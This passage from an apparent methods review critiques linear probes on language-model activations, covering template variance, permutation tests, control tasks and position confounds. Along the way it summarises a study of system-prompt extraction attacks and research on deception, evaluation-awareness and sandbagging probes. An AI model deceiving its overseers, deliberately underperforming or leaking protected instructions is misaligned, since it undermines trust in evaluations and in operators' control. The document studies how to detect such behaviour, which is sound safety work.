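Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₜ/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

where k is the number of templates and n is the number of blocks of items, meaning the individual texts. The terms are:

- σ²ₘ is the variance due to stable differences between models.
- σ²ₘₜ is the variance that arises because some templates favour some models.
- σ²ₘᵢ is the same for items.
- σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance.

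Eρ² is 1 if the comparison reflects only stable differences between models and 0 if it reflects none. A template that raises every model's score equally doesn't affect Eρ², because the differences stay the same.

If we set σ²ₘ to 1, Noël's results imply that σ²ₘₜ is about 46 and σ²ₘᵢ about 3.4. With one template and an unlimited number of items, the last two terms of the denominator disappear and the reliability is

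1/(1 + 46) ≈ 0.021

With one template and one sample of items, as in current practice, it is 0.018, so collecting more items achieves almost nothing. With unlimited templates and the four blocks of items in Noël's design, it is

1/(1 + 3.4/4) ≈ 0.54

Items do matter once there are many templates. Doubling the number of blocks to eight would raise this limit from 0.54 to about 0.70.

Researchers often aim for a reliability of 0.80. With four blocks of items and the differences between models that Noël measured, no number of templates would reach it. About nine templates would be enough if the models differed as much as published scores suggest, but this assumption is generous because the published scores of these four models span 0.102, while their averages over the 36 templates span only 0.023. Noël also treated evaluation and deployment descriptions as separate sources of variance, and calculated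 that 56 evaluation descriptions would be needed.

Technical details that papers rarely report also mattered. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published description. They differed in which layers and tokens they included, whether they shortened long prompts, and how they encoded line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

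### Do the findings hold for other models?

All these estimates come from four models of one family, so Noël repeated the experiment on two more families.

| Family | Models | Range of correlations with size | Positive correlations | Variance due to the model | σ²ₘₜ/σ²ₘᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 7.7 |
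| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 2.1 |

In every family, the correlation could be positive or negative depending on the template, and templates interacted with models more than items did. But the size of these effects varied greatly between families, with the model's share of the variance 16 times as large in OLMo-2 as in Qwen2.5. Each figure is based on only four to six models. The 0.8% figure is therefore best understood as a result for one family, not as a general property of these probes.

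Most correlations were positive in all three families, so the score may tend to rise with size. This is weak evidence because the 36 templates share 12 descriptions and are therefore not independent. Noël draws conclusions about the measurement and leaves open whether models represent being evaluated.

Noël also re-examined the report by Chaudhary and colleagues that evaluation awareness grows with model size. Their score is the maximum over layers, and choosing the best of many layers gives a score above zero even when there is nothing to detect. Larger models usually have more layers, so this alone could produce a trend. Noël estimated the effect for each of the 15 models and subtracted it, and the correlation with size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. This correction doesn't address the choice of template. Testing that would require rerunning models of up to 70 billion parameters with other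 wordings.

Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the Qwen family, whose smaller models scored unusually high. They suggested these models might have seen the benchmark in training. In Noël's experiment, the smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones with 18 of the 36 templates. Having seen the benchmark should affect a model's scores with any template, so the high scores could also come from the templates' wording.

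Choosing a template or probe by its score makes results harder to interpret. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, predicted human ratings of how concrete a noun is from the activation at the last token of a prompt. The correlation with the ratings was about 0.98 when the noun was the last word of the prompt and about 0.80 when other words followed. They used the prompt with the highest correlation. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict ratings, but the result then describes the best template they found. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best layer for each probe by its AUROC on the same 400 prompts, so those AUROCs are probably somewhat too high.

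### Probes that worked on new prompts

Some probes transfer to new templates. In *I've Decided to Leak*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that try to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the company that runs it. They combined 212 system prompts with 44 attacks and recorded whether the model revealed its instructions at least once in 17 attempts. They trained a linear probe to predict this from the model's activations before it wrote anything.

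The researchers left 42 system prompts and eight attacks out of training so they could test separately on new system prompts, new attacks, and both together. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Model | Neither new | New system prompts | New attacks | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.938 | 0.905 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.958 | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.928 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.907 | 0.904 |

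The largest drop was 0.033, so the probes can't have depended much on recognising particular system prompts or attacks. This is also a better test than many others because the labels record what the model did, so a prompt's source doesn't automatically determine its label.

The paper's conclusion that the probes detect an "intent" to leak is less certain. Some attacks probably work better because their wording is more direct or forceful, and a probe that detected such wording could also predict which new attacks would succeed. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with probes that had random weights, which scored close to 0.5. This shows that training was necessary, but a text-only baseline tested on the same new attacks would be more informative. All the attacks came from one benchmark, and eight new ones are a small sample. Another weakness is that the researchers chose the layer for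 the 7B Qwen model after comparing results on the combinations in which both parts were new. However, they used about the same relative depth for the other two models, whose scores also held up.

### Repairing a probe with more varied training data

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) shows that failure on new templates need not be permanent. The study trained probes on Gemma 3 models, which answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary prompts but failed when the style of the text changed.

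The eight styles included pirate talk, slang, poetry and formal academic prose. Papernotes' 2026 summary of the paper gives average results for the two models the study retrained.

| Training data | Tested on | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | All eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Ordinary prompts and four styles | The other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

For the 27B model, the original probe scored 0.485, no better than chance. A new probe trained on four styles scored a nearly perfect 0.983 on four others that were not in its training data. The two rows don't cover the same styles, so the exact improvement is uncertain, but a difference in difficulty could hardly explain so large a rise. The activations must have contained a usable signal, and the narrow training data had led the first probe to a direction that worked in only one style.

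This signal might be the instruction to give false answers, which was in the system prompt for the deceptive examples in every style. According to Papernotes, the model answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, yet this did not affect the probe's AUROC. This result fits a probe that detected the instruction, since one that detected actual deception should give lower scores when the model told the truth.

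Tests on other kinds of deception support this doubt. In the same study, probes trained on one kind did not transfer reliably to others. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar failure for probes trained on role-played deception and tested on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. The AUROC was below 0.3 in all five models, so the probes generally ranked honest responses as more deceptive than sandbagged ones. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a researcher would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to reverse them.

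## What do shuffled labels test, and what do they miss?

Many probing studies report that their probe fell to chance when they retrained it on shuffled labels. This shows that the original score was not luck, but a probe that relies on a confound also falls to chance. The terminology adds to the confusion, because researchers use similar names for procedures that answer different questions. Abdelwahab and colleagues, for example, use "control task" for retraining on random labels, retraining on random inputs and reducing the probe's size. Three procedures that involve random labels are worth keeping apart:

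- A permutation test shuffles all the labels, to find out whether the real score is higher than chance would produce.
- A restricted shuffle exchanges labels only among examples with the same value of a suspected confound, to find out whether the score is higher than that confound would produce.
- A control task gives a fixed random label to each unit that recurs in the data, such as a word, to find out how much the probe can memorise.

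### Permutation tests

To run a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the labels, retrains the probe, records its score and repeats this many times. If b of the N shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(N + 1)

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports this value for all five representations it tested, so no shuffled run matched the real score for any of them.

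Retraining a probe thousands of times can be slow. Braun avoids this by using ridge regression, whose predictions are a linear function of the labels. The researcher computes that function once from the activations, and each shuffle then takes only one matrix multiplication, a shortcut that logistic regression doesn't allow. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles at each of 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop.

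The shuffled runs must repeat every choice the researcher made by looking at scores, including the choice of layer. With shuffled labels, each layer's AUROC varies around 0.5 by chance, so choosing the best layer means choosing an upward fluctuation. If the results from ten layers were independent, at least one layer would pass a test at the 5% level about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the real chance is smaller.

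*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that predict whether answers to medical questions are correct. With shuffled training labels, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, but the AUROC at the best layer for each combination of model and writing style averaged 0.557 and reached 0.622. Probes trained on real labels scored 0.710 to 0.770, which is still higher than the shuffled-label scores, but by a smaller margin than a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

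A shuffled-label test can account for the choice of the best layer by choosing it again in every shuffled run and comparing the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) does this for a measure of how far apart two groups of benchmark tasks lie in the activations.

### How a confound passes the test

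In the earlier example of 500 evaluation and 500 deployment prompts, a rule based only on layout was 90% accurate. The table shows how shuffling the labels changes the counts.

| Labels | Multiple choice: evaluation / deployment | Other layout: evaluation / deployment | Accuracy from layout alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 450 / 50 | 50 / 450 | 90% |
| Full shuffle (average) | 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | 50% |
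| Restricted shuffle | 450 / 50 | 50 / 450 | 90% |

A full shuffle breaks the label's link to the layout as well as its link to the concept. A probe that detects only layout therefore scores 90% with the real labels and about 50% with shuffled ones. On a test set of 200 prompts, the shuffled scores would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The real score would be more than 11 standard deviations above their average, so the p-value would be as small as the number of shuffles allows.

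Sahoo and colleagues' probe for types of reasoning also passed a permutation test, although each type came from its own benchmark. A full shuffle can rule out correlations that arise by chance in a sample, but not a real confound. Yet some studies treat a significant result as evidence against confounds. The study of states of mind presents its test as a way to rule out "spurious correlations", and the medical study concludes from its shuffle that the probe detects correctness and "not spurious structure in the hidden states".

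### Shuffling within groups

A restricted shuffle exchanges labels among the multiple-choice prompts and, separately, among the others. Each group keeps the same number of each label, so layout predicts the shuffled labels as well as it predicted the real ones. If the probe detects only layout, it will score about 90% on both real and shuffled labels, and the p-value will usually be large. If it scores clearly higher on the real labels, the activations must contain some information about the label beyond layout.

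Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, used this method for predictions from brain scans, with gender or scanning site as the confound. The null hypothesis is that the scan contains no information about the target among people with the same value of the confound.

When the confound completely determines the label, a restricted shuffle changes no labels. All of Sahoo and colleagues' LogiQA questions have the label "deductive", for example, so shuffling labels within each benchmark leaves every label where it was. Every shuffled run gives the same score as the real one, and the p-value is 1. This result is correct, because the dataset can't separate source from reasoning type.

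Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, applied the method to classifiers that diagnosed Parkinson's disease from the way people walked. Participants with the disease tended to be older, and age also affects walking. The classifiers had an AUROC above 0.81. When the researchers shuffled the diagnoses only among people of the same gender and age group, the average AUROC was still about 0.7, so the classifiers had learned something besides the disease. A full shuffle would have given about 0.5 and would not have revealed this. After the researchers matched patients and healthy participants by age and gender, the restricted shuffle also gave about 0.5.

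The groups must be narrow enough that the confound varies little within each one. With only two age groups, 18 to 58 and 59 to 99, the shuffled scores were much lower, because age still varied within each group and the shuffle broke its link with the diagnosis there. Three groups captured most of the effect, four captured slightly more, and a fifth made no further difference. A researcher who groups prompts by length must also decide how narrow to make the groups. A restricted shuffle controls only for the confounds that define the groups, so a probe that relies on some other cue can still pass.

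It is tempting to treat the average shuffled score as the confound's contribution to the real one, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues did at first. A year later, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders on mobile health diagnostic applications*, showed that this is generally wrong. For a feature X, a label Y and a confound A, the average covariance between the feature and the shuffled label Y* is

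E[Cov(X, Y*)] = Cov(X, A) · Cov(Y, A) / Var(A)

A feature that depends only on the label still correlates with the confound, because the label does. The restricted shuffle then gives a score above chance even if the confound has no direct effect on the feature. The table shows this for the example of 1,000 prompts, assuming that each probe finds the best rule.

| What the activations record | Real labels | Restricted shuffle |
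|---|---|---|
| Layout only | 90% | 90% |
| Test status only | 100% | 82% |
| Both | 100% | 90% |

In the second row, 90% of the multiple-choice prompts are evaluations, and a random 90% of them have the label "evaluation" after the shuffle. The true and shuffled labels agree for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the prompts in each layout. A probe that detects only test status therefore scores 82% on the shuffled labels without using layout. The test still works, because the probe's score of 100% on the true labels is far above 82%, but the 82% doesn't measure how much the probe relied on layout.

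Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest checking more directly whether the classifier's output still correlates with the label among examples with the same value of the confound, and whether it still correlates with the confound among examples with the same label. With these checks, they found that a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) still learned participants' ages after they regressed age out of the walking data.

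### Shuffling whole groups

Researchers often collect several examples from the same source, such as several attempts at one maths problem. If all the examples from each source have the same label, researchers should keep those examples together and shuffle the labels between sources, rather than between individual examples.

Suppose there are ten templates with 100 prompts each, five templates for evaluation and five for deployment, and the researcher tests the probe only on templates it has not seen. A probe that detects only the template will classify all 100 prompts in a template correctly or all of them incorrectly. It has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight of the ten templates right, which would give an accuracy of 80% or more. If the researcher shuffles the 1,000 labels one by one, the shuffled scores will have a standard deviation of only about 1.6 percentage points, and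 80% will look like overwhelming evidence. Shuffling by template gives a standard deviation of about 16 points, which puts 80% less than two standard deviations above chance.

Shuffling by group also shows how little data there may be. There are 252 ways to label ten templates with five in each class. Swapping the names of the two classes doesn't change the accuracy, so every score occurs at least twice and the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. With six templates it is 2/20, or 0.1, so no result could reach the usual threshold of 0.05. *Multi-level block permutation*, a paper on statistical methods for brain imaging, describes some loss of power as unavoidable when researchers restrict shuffling to respect the dependence between observations, but the restriction keeps the rate of false positives under control.

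Group shuffles can also reveal a leak between training and test data. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019), Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues studied voice recordings from 22 people, half of them with Parkinson's disease. They split the data by recording, so the same person's voice could be in both the training and test sets. They then shuffled the diagnoses by person, which gave all of a person's recordings the same new label. The AUROC averaged about 0.95 with the shuffled diagnoses and was no higher with the real ones. The classifier had mostly learned to recognise the 22 voices. Shuffling recording by recording would have hidden this, because recognising a voice doesn't help if its recordings have different labels.

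*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* used the same check on classifiers of movement data and also found evidence that they recognised individuals. A classifier trained to identify the participants was 100% accurate. Splitting the data by person prevents this problem.

When every token in a text has its own label, the labels can be shuffled in other ways. *Refit the Probe* (2026) moves the whole sequence of labels from one text to another, which preserves any relationship between position and label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels among activations at the same position.

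### Random directions for untrained probes

A difference-of-means probe for evaluation awareness often comes from one set of prompts and is then scored on another. Noël adapted the shuffled-label control to this case. The directions came from Archit Manek's *Representational depth of evaluation awareness shifts with scale in open-weight language models* (2026), which used 204 questions about evaluation, each with two opposite answers. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i, the real direction is the average of the differences aᵢ − bᵢ. Noël gave each difference a random sign sᵢ of +1 or −1 before averaging:

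d(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

Shuffling the labels leaves the questions, layers and scoring prompts the same, but the resulting direction no longer points consistently from one answer to the other. A real direction has to score higher than the average of these shuffled-label directions.

Noël calculated this floor for four Qwen2.5 models using two prompt formats, because Manek's code contained both and did not record which one had produced the published results. The floor was between 70% and 116% of the published score, where the score is the distance between the AUROC and 0.5. The floor exceeded the published score only for the 7B model, which had a score of 0.190 and floors of 0.220 and 0.203. The 0.5B model's published score of 0.211 was two standard deviations above the floor with one format (0.148) but barely above it with the other (0.206). No model's published score was two standard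 deviations above the floor with both formats.

The floor is above zero partly because the score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5, in either direction, at any layer. But this can't explain floors as high as 0.2. If the labels on 400 scoring prompts, split evenly between the two classes, were pure noise, the AUROC at one layer would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the largest distance from 0.5 across ten independent layers would be only about 0.05.

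The rest comes from the scoring prompts, whose two classes differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them to some extent. Noël estimates the effect for a random direction with

AUROC ≈ Φ(d′/√2), where d′² ≈ |δ|²/tr(Σ)

Here δ is the difference between the classes' average activations, tr(Σ) is the total variance within the classes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and Noël observed 0.599. Taking the maximum over layers raises the AUROC further.

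Noël also tested directions for evaluation awareness and for refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests. Only three of the 11 combinations of model and concept exceeded the floor by two standard deviations. The results also depend on the choice of control. On Noël's own directions for evaluation awareness, six of seven models scored below a floor based on random vectors, but only three scored below the one based on permuted labels.

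As Noël points out, a score below the floor doesn't show that a model lacks the concept. The sign-flip control can also be too strict when the pairs agree closely. If every difference aᵢ − bᵢ were the same vector, random signs would only change the average's length or reverse it, and neither affects the score. The "random" direction would then score exactly as well as the real one. Manek's questions are far from this extreme, since the difference for a single question has a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction. For Noël's prompts the cosine is 0.9925, so sign flips would be a poor control.

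### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed a different worry, that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If "ran" drew the tag for adjectives, every "ran" in the training and test data was labeled an adjective.

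Because each word always gets the same tag, a probe can do well on held-out text by memorising each word's tag. An ordinary shuffle would give the same word different tags in different places, so even a probe with a huge memory would score at chance on held-out text. The shuffle would therefore not measure the probe's ability to memorise.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

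| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate, but the one with a large hidden layer is much better at memorising arbitrary tags. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy, so most of the probe's capacity was unnecessary. The most popular way to restrain probes was dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs and units during training, but it did not reliably help.

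Selectivity and accuracy also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses word identity to predict parts of speech.

A control task only tests whether a probe relies on the unit that received the random labels, here the word. Most prompts in a safety dataset are unique, so giving each prompt a random label is the same as shuffling the labels. The layout probe would score 90% on the real labels and 50% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 40 points. This is a counterexample to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability that describes control tasks simply as random labels and takes high selectivity to mean that "the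 representation genuinely encodes the target property".

### Does selectivity measure the model or the probe?

Hewitt and Liang argued that only the probe itself can learn a control task, because the model can't have represented random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task and about 94% on the real task. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite.

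Hewitt and Liang's results also show that the control score depends on the model's activations. The same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, which is close to how Hewitt and Liang describe probing.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how hard the labels are to learn instead of how accurately a probe predicts them. In their setup, Alice knows the activations and the labels, while Bob knows only the activations. Alice sends Bob a small first batch of labels, and both train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to compress the next batch, which takes −log₂ p bits for each label to which the probe gives probability p. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The total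 number of bits sent is the description length, which is short if the probe can learn the pattern from few examples. On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers was less accurate on real parts of speech (93.7%) than on the control task (96.3%), so its selectivity was negative. But the real labels took 173 kilobits and the random ones 302. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order in eight cases and description length in none. Description length is therefore a more stable measure than selectivity, but it does not protect against a confound such as layout, which is probably easy to learn and would give a short code.

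Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the labels T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains given the activations. The difference is the information the activations carry about the label. Any imperfect probe underestimates this information, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. On this view, it makes no difference whether the probe learned the task or the activations encode it. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although knowing a language involves memorising many words. They consider a control task a poor imitation of a linguistic task because its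 best solution is a lookup table.

They still wanted a baseline, so they replaced each activation with a vector that depended only on the word and measured how much information was lost. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits, and fastText vectors, which ignore context, reduced it to 0.39. BERT beat fastText in only five of 11 languages. Using a vector that depends only on the prompt's layout would measure what the activations add to layout, much as conditional probing does. This approach is therefore more useful against confounds than selectivity, if the researcher knows which confound to test. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent if the control is random.

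The approach has the same difficulty as a very strong text-only baseline, because the activations contain no more information than the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about language but nothing about BERT. They concede that people who prefer simple probes may be interested in how easily a probe can extract the information, but they leave it to others to define ease of extraction.

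## How can token position produce the result?

A researcher who trains a probe has to decide which tokens' activations to give it. This choice can produce a high score in at least three ways, even if the network doesn't represent the concept:

- The label may vary along the text while the activations reveal the place. If a researcher labels each passage of a solution "calculation" or "final answer", most final answers come at the end, so a probe that detects only how far along a token is will do well.
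- The two classes may end in different kinds of token. If test questions end with a question mark and user requests with a full stop, a probe on the last token can separate them by punctuation.
- Averaging may give the same words a different weight in each class. Suppose every response opens with the same ten-token greeting. The greeting makes up a fifth of a 50-token response but a twentieth of a 200-token one. If deceptive responses are shorter, their averages contain more of the greeting, and a probe can use this to tell them apart.

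### Labels that vary along a chain of reasoning

Activations reveal a token's position to some extent. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) divided chains of reasoning into ten equal parts and found that linear probes could predict which part an activation came from, though less accurately in long chains.

This was a problem for Mehrafarin and Konstas, who studied which activations in a chain of reasoning help a model reach the right answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, they had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve questions from 25 tasks step by step, and saved the activations at every token the models wrote. They then gave each model the same question with an instruction to answer directly, replaced its activation at the last prompt token with a saved one (called patching), and let it continue. If the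 model now answered correctly, they labelled the saved activation "recovering", and otherwise "failed".

They labelled 1.77 million activations per layer for LLaMA. On average over the tasks, 17% were labelled as recovering. They then tested whether a linear probe could predict the label from the saved activation on questions outside its training data.

Activations from early in the chain of thought are more likely to be recovering. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) had already measured this on the maths benchmark GSM8K. The table shows what LLaMA did after a patch, grouped by the part of the chain the activation came from.

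| Part of the chain | Right answer | Wrote out full reasoning | Wrote only a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 33.6% | 21.9% | 32.9% |
| Second quarter | 25.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Third quarter | 24.9% | 13.9% | 40.0% |
| Last quarter | 22.0% | 9.8% | 48.6% |

The last two columns suggest why. An early activation more often makes the model reason step by step, and the model was right 62.5% of the time when it did. A late activation more often makes the model state a number immediately, and only 10.8% of those answers were right.

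The advantage of early activations depends on how many tokens the model is allowed to write. When the researchers allowed fewer than 25 tokens, the last quarter did best, although they tried at least 50 combinations of position and layer to find this. Mehrafarin and Konstas allowed 400 tokens, which should favour early activations.

Because of this trend, a probe that ranked activations only by quarter would have an AUROC of about 0.56, assuming each quarter supplies the same number of activations. A finer measure of position might score higher, and the trend may be steeper in other tasks.

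### Two controls for position

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two more sets of probes to find out how much position contributed. The first set was trained on a control task that gave all activations at the same position the same random label. The second was trained on the real labels after a restricted shuffle, which exchanged labels only among activations at the same position. The table gives the average AUROC over the 25 tasks.

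| Labels | LLaMA, layer 29 | Qwen, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

If each position has one random label, a probe that could identify every position exactly would score 1.0. The linear probe scored 0.615 on this control, so it could identify positions only roughly, or at least could not learn arbitrary labels for them.

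The shuffle within positions measures how well position alone predicts the real labels, because a probe that detects only position would score about the same before and after it. LLaMA's probe scored 0.836 before the shuffle and 0.552 after, so position can explain only a small part of its result. The real probe also outscored the shuffled one in every task for both models.

Position explains even less of the probes' performance on new tasks. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained LLaMA probes on one task and tested them on another, probes trained on the real labels averaged 0.663 and probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.518.

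The shuffle does not rule out other explanations. It exchanges labels between questions, so a probe that only recognised easy questions would still score higher than the shuffled baseline. This could happen in practice, because chains that end in the right answer usually contain a larger share of recovering activations than chains that end in a wrong one. Calculating the AUROC separately within each question would remove this cue.

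The control may also miss part of the position effect. If position means the token's number in the chain, as the paper's notation suggests, token 100 may be near the end of one chain and in the middle of another, and a probe could still use this difference in relative position.

The kind of token is another possible cue. In the earlier study of GSM8K, patches from LLaMA's activations at verbs led to the right answer 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for numbers used in a calculation. At any given position, some chains have a verb and others a number, so a probe that detects only the kind of token could score above the shuffled-label baseline. The researchers could test this by shuffling labels only among tokens of the same kind at similar positions.

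Qwen's probe was near chance on one task, Causal Judgement, with an AUROC of 0.524. The control with one random label per position scored slightly higher, at 0.545. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that Qwen encodes the two classes less distinctly on this task. Noisy labels may also be responsible. Qwen answered only 55% of the yes-or-no questions correctly with step-by-step reasoning and 56% without. If the model is mostly guessing, many patches will lead to the right answer by luck.

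### Classifiers that see only the position

A simpler check is to train a classifier on position alone. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, a study of whether activations distinguish the operations in a model's reasoning. GPT-5 divided the models' solutions into passages and gave each passage one of eight labels, such as recalling a formula, doing arithmetic or stating the final answer.

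For the position-only baseline, the researchers divided each solution into 50 equal intervals and trained a logistic regression on which interval a passage occupied. They also trained classifiers on word counts. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the eight operations.

| Model | Position only | Text only | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
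| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Position is clearly informative, especially about operations that usually occur in the same place, such as stating the final answer, but the position-only baseline scores far below the probe. The text-only baseline comes closer, trailing the probe by only 0.041 in Qwen2.5-7B. A classifier given both position and word counts would be harder to beat than one given either alone, because each probably contains some information that the other lacks.

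Jeong and colleagues also tested the Qwen3-8B probe separately on passages from each fifth of the solutions, without retraining it. The AUROCs, from the first fifth to the last, were 0.973, 0.930, 0.947, 0.916 and 0.927. Position varies little within a fifth, so a probe that relied mainly on position should have done much worse.

These tests were small, with at most 20 passages per operation in each fifth. They left out any operation with fewer than ten passages in that fifth, so the probe had to distinguish seven operations in the first fifth and five in each of the others. The five scores are therefore not directly comparable with the overall 0.937.

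### A case where the length of the text was enough

In one experiment, Subhnil and colleagues, whose probes for wrong answers only narrowly beat a text baseline, tried to find the step at which a solution to a maths problem became unrecoverable. A rule based on length did at least as well as any single probe.

To label the failing step, the researchers cut each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens. They had the model continue from each of the first few steps and then from every second step, usually eight times each, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. The failing step is the first one where this rate is at most 10% and stays there for the rest of the solution.

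Failing steps tend to come late. The median was 70% of the way through the solution for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. The researchers therefore used a baseline with a single parameter:

t = round(f × (L − 1))

L is the number of steps, t is the predicted step, and f is a fraction fitted on other problems. With f = 0.75 and 21 steps numbered 0 to 20, the rule always predicts step 15. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two steps of the labelled step.

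The main probe was a transformer that read activations from the whole solution and learned to predict the failing step directly. The researchers trained it ten times on the 4B model, using five random seeds for each of two versions of the training objective. None of the ten runs beat the length rule on the 2,289 test solutions. The rule was correct on 46.9% of them, while the probes averaged 46.3% with one objective and 45.2% with the other.

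In the better version, the probe scored 0.6 percentage points lower than the rule, with a 95% interval for the difference from −2.6 to 1.4. The probe may be as good as the rule, but there is no sign in this experiment that a single probe is better. On the 8B model, the researchers tested only a different probe, trained to predict the success rates. It was correct on 42.9% of the solutions, while the rule was correct on 50.3%.

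The 4B probe did not simply reproduce the rule, though. In each run, exactly one of the probe and the rule was correct on about a third of the solutions, and the probe was the correct one in about half of these cases. At least one was correct on roughly 64% of solutions, although nobody can tell in advance which one to rely on.

Averaging the five probes' predictions cancels some of their errors. With one objective, the average beat the length rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0). With the other, it led by 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.0), which is compatible with no improvement. These results are some evidence that the activations contain information about the failing step beyond length, but the first interval barely excludes zero.

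In another of the study's comparisons, the probe for wrong answers predicted a lower chance of success at the failing step than at the other steps. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers compared the failing step only with steps at a similar relative position. Without that control, they could have mistaken what was mostly an effect of position for evidence that the probe had detected the failure.

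| Model | Difference from all other steps | Difference from steps at a similar position |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | −0.021 | −0.002 |
| 8B | −0.035 | −0.005 |

The remaining difference is compatible with zero for the 4B model. For the 8B model it is reliably below zero, but the difference is half a percentage point in the predicted chance of success.

A mistake in handling padding (filler tokens that bring texts in a batch to equal length) limits what the localisation experiment shows about activations. The researchers meant to read the last token of each step, but the mistake moved every read-out position earlier, by up to 512 tokens. For about half of the solutions, the activation meant for the final step came from an earlier step. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with corrected positions. Each step has at least 400 tokens, so the mistake should have moved a position back by no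 more than one step, and the scoring allowed an error of two steps. But the probe still lacked the activations at the ends of the steps, which may be the most informative.

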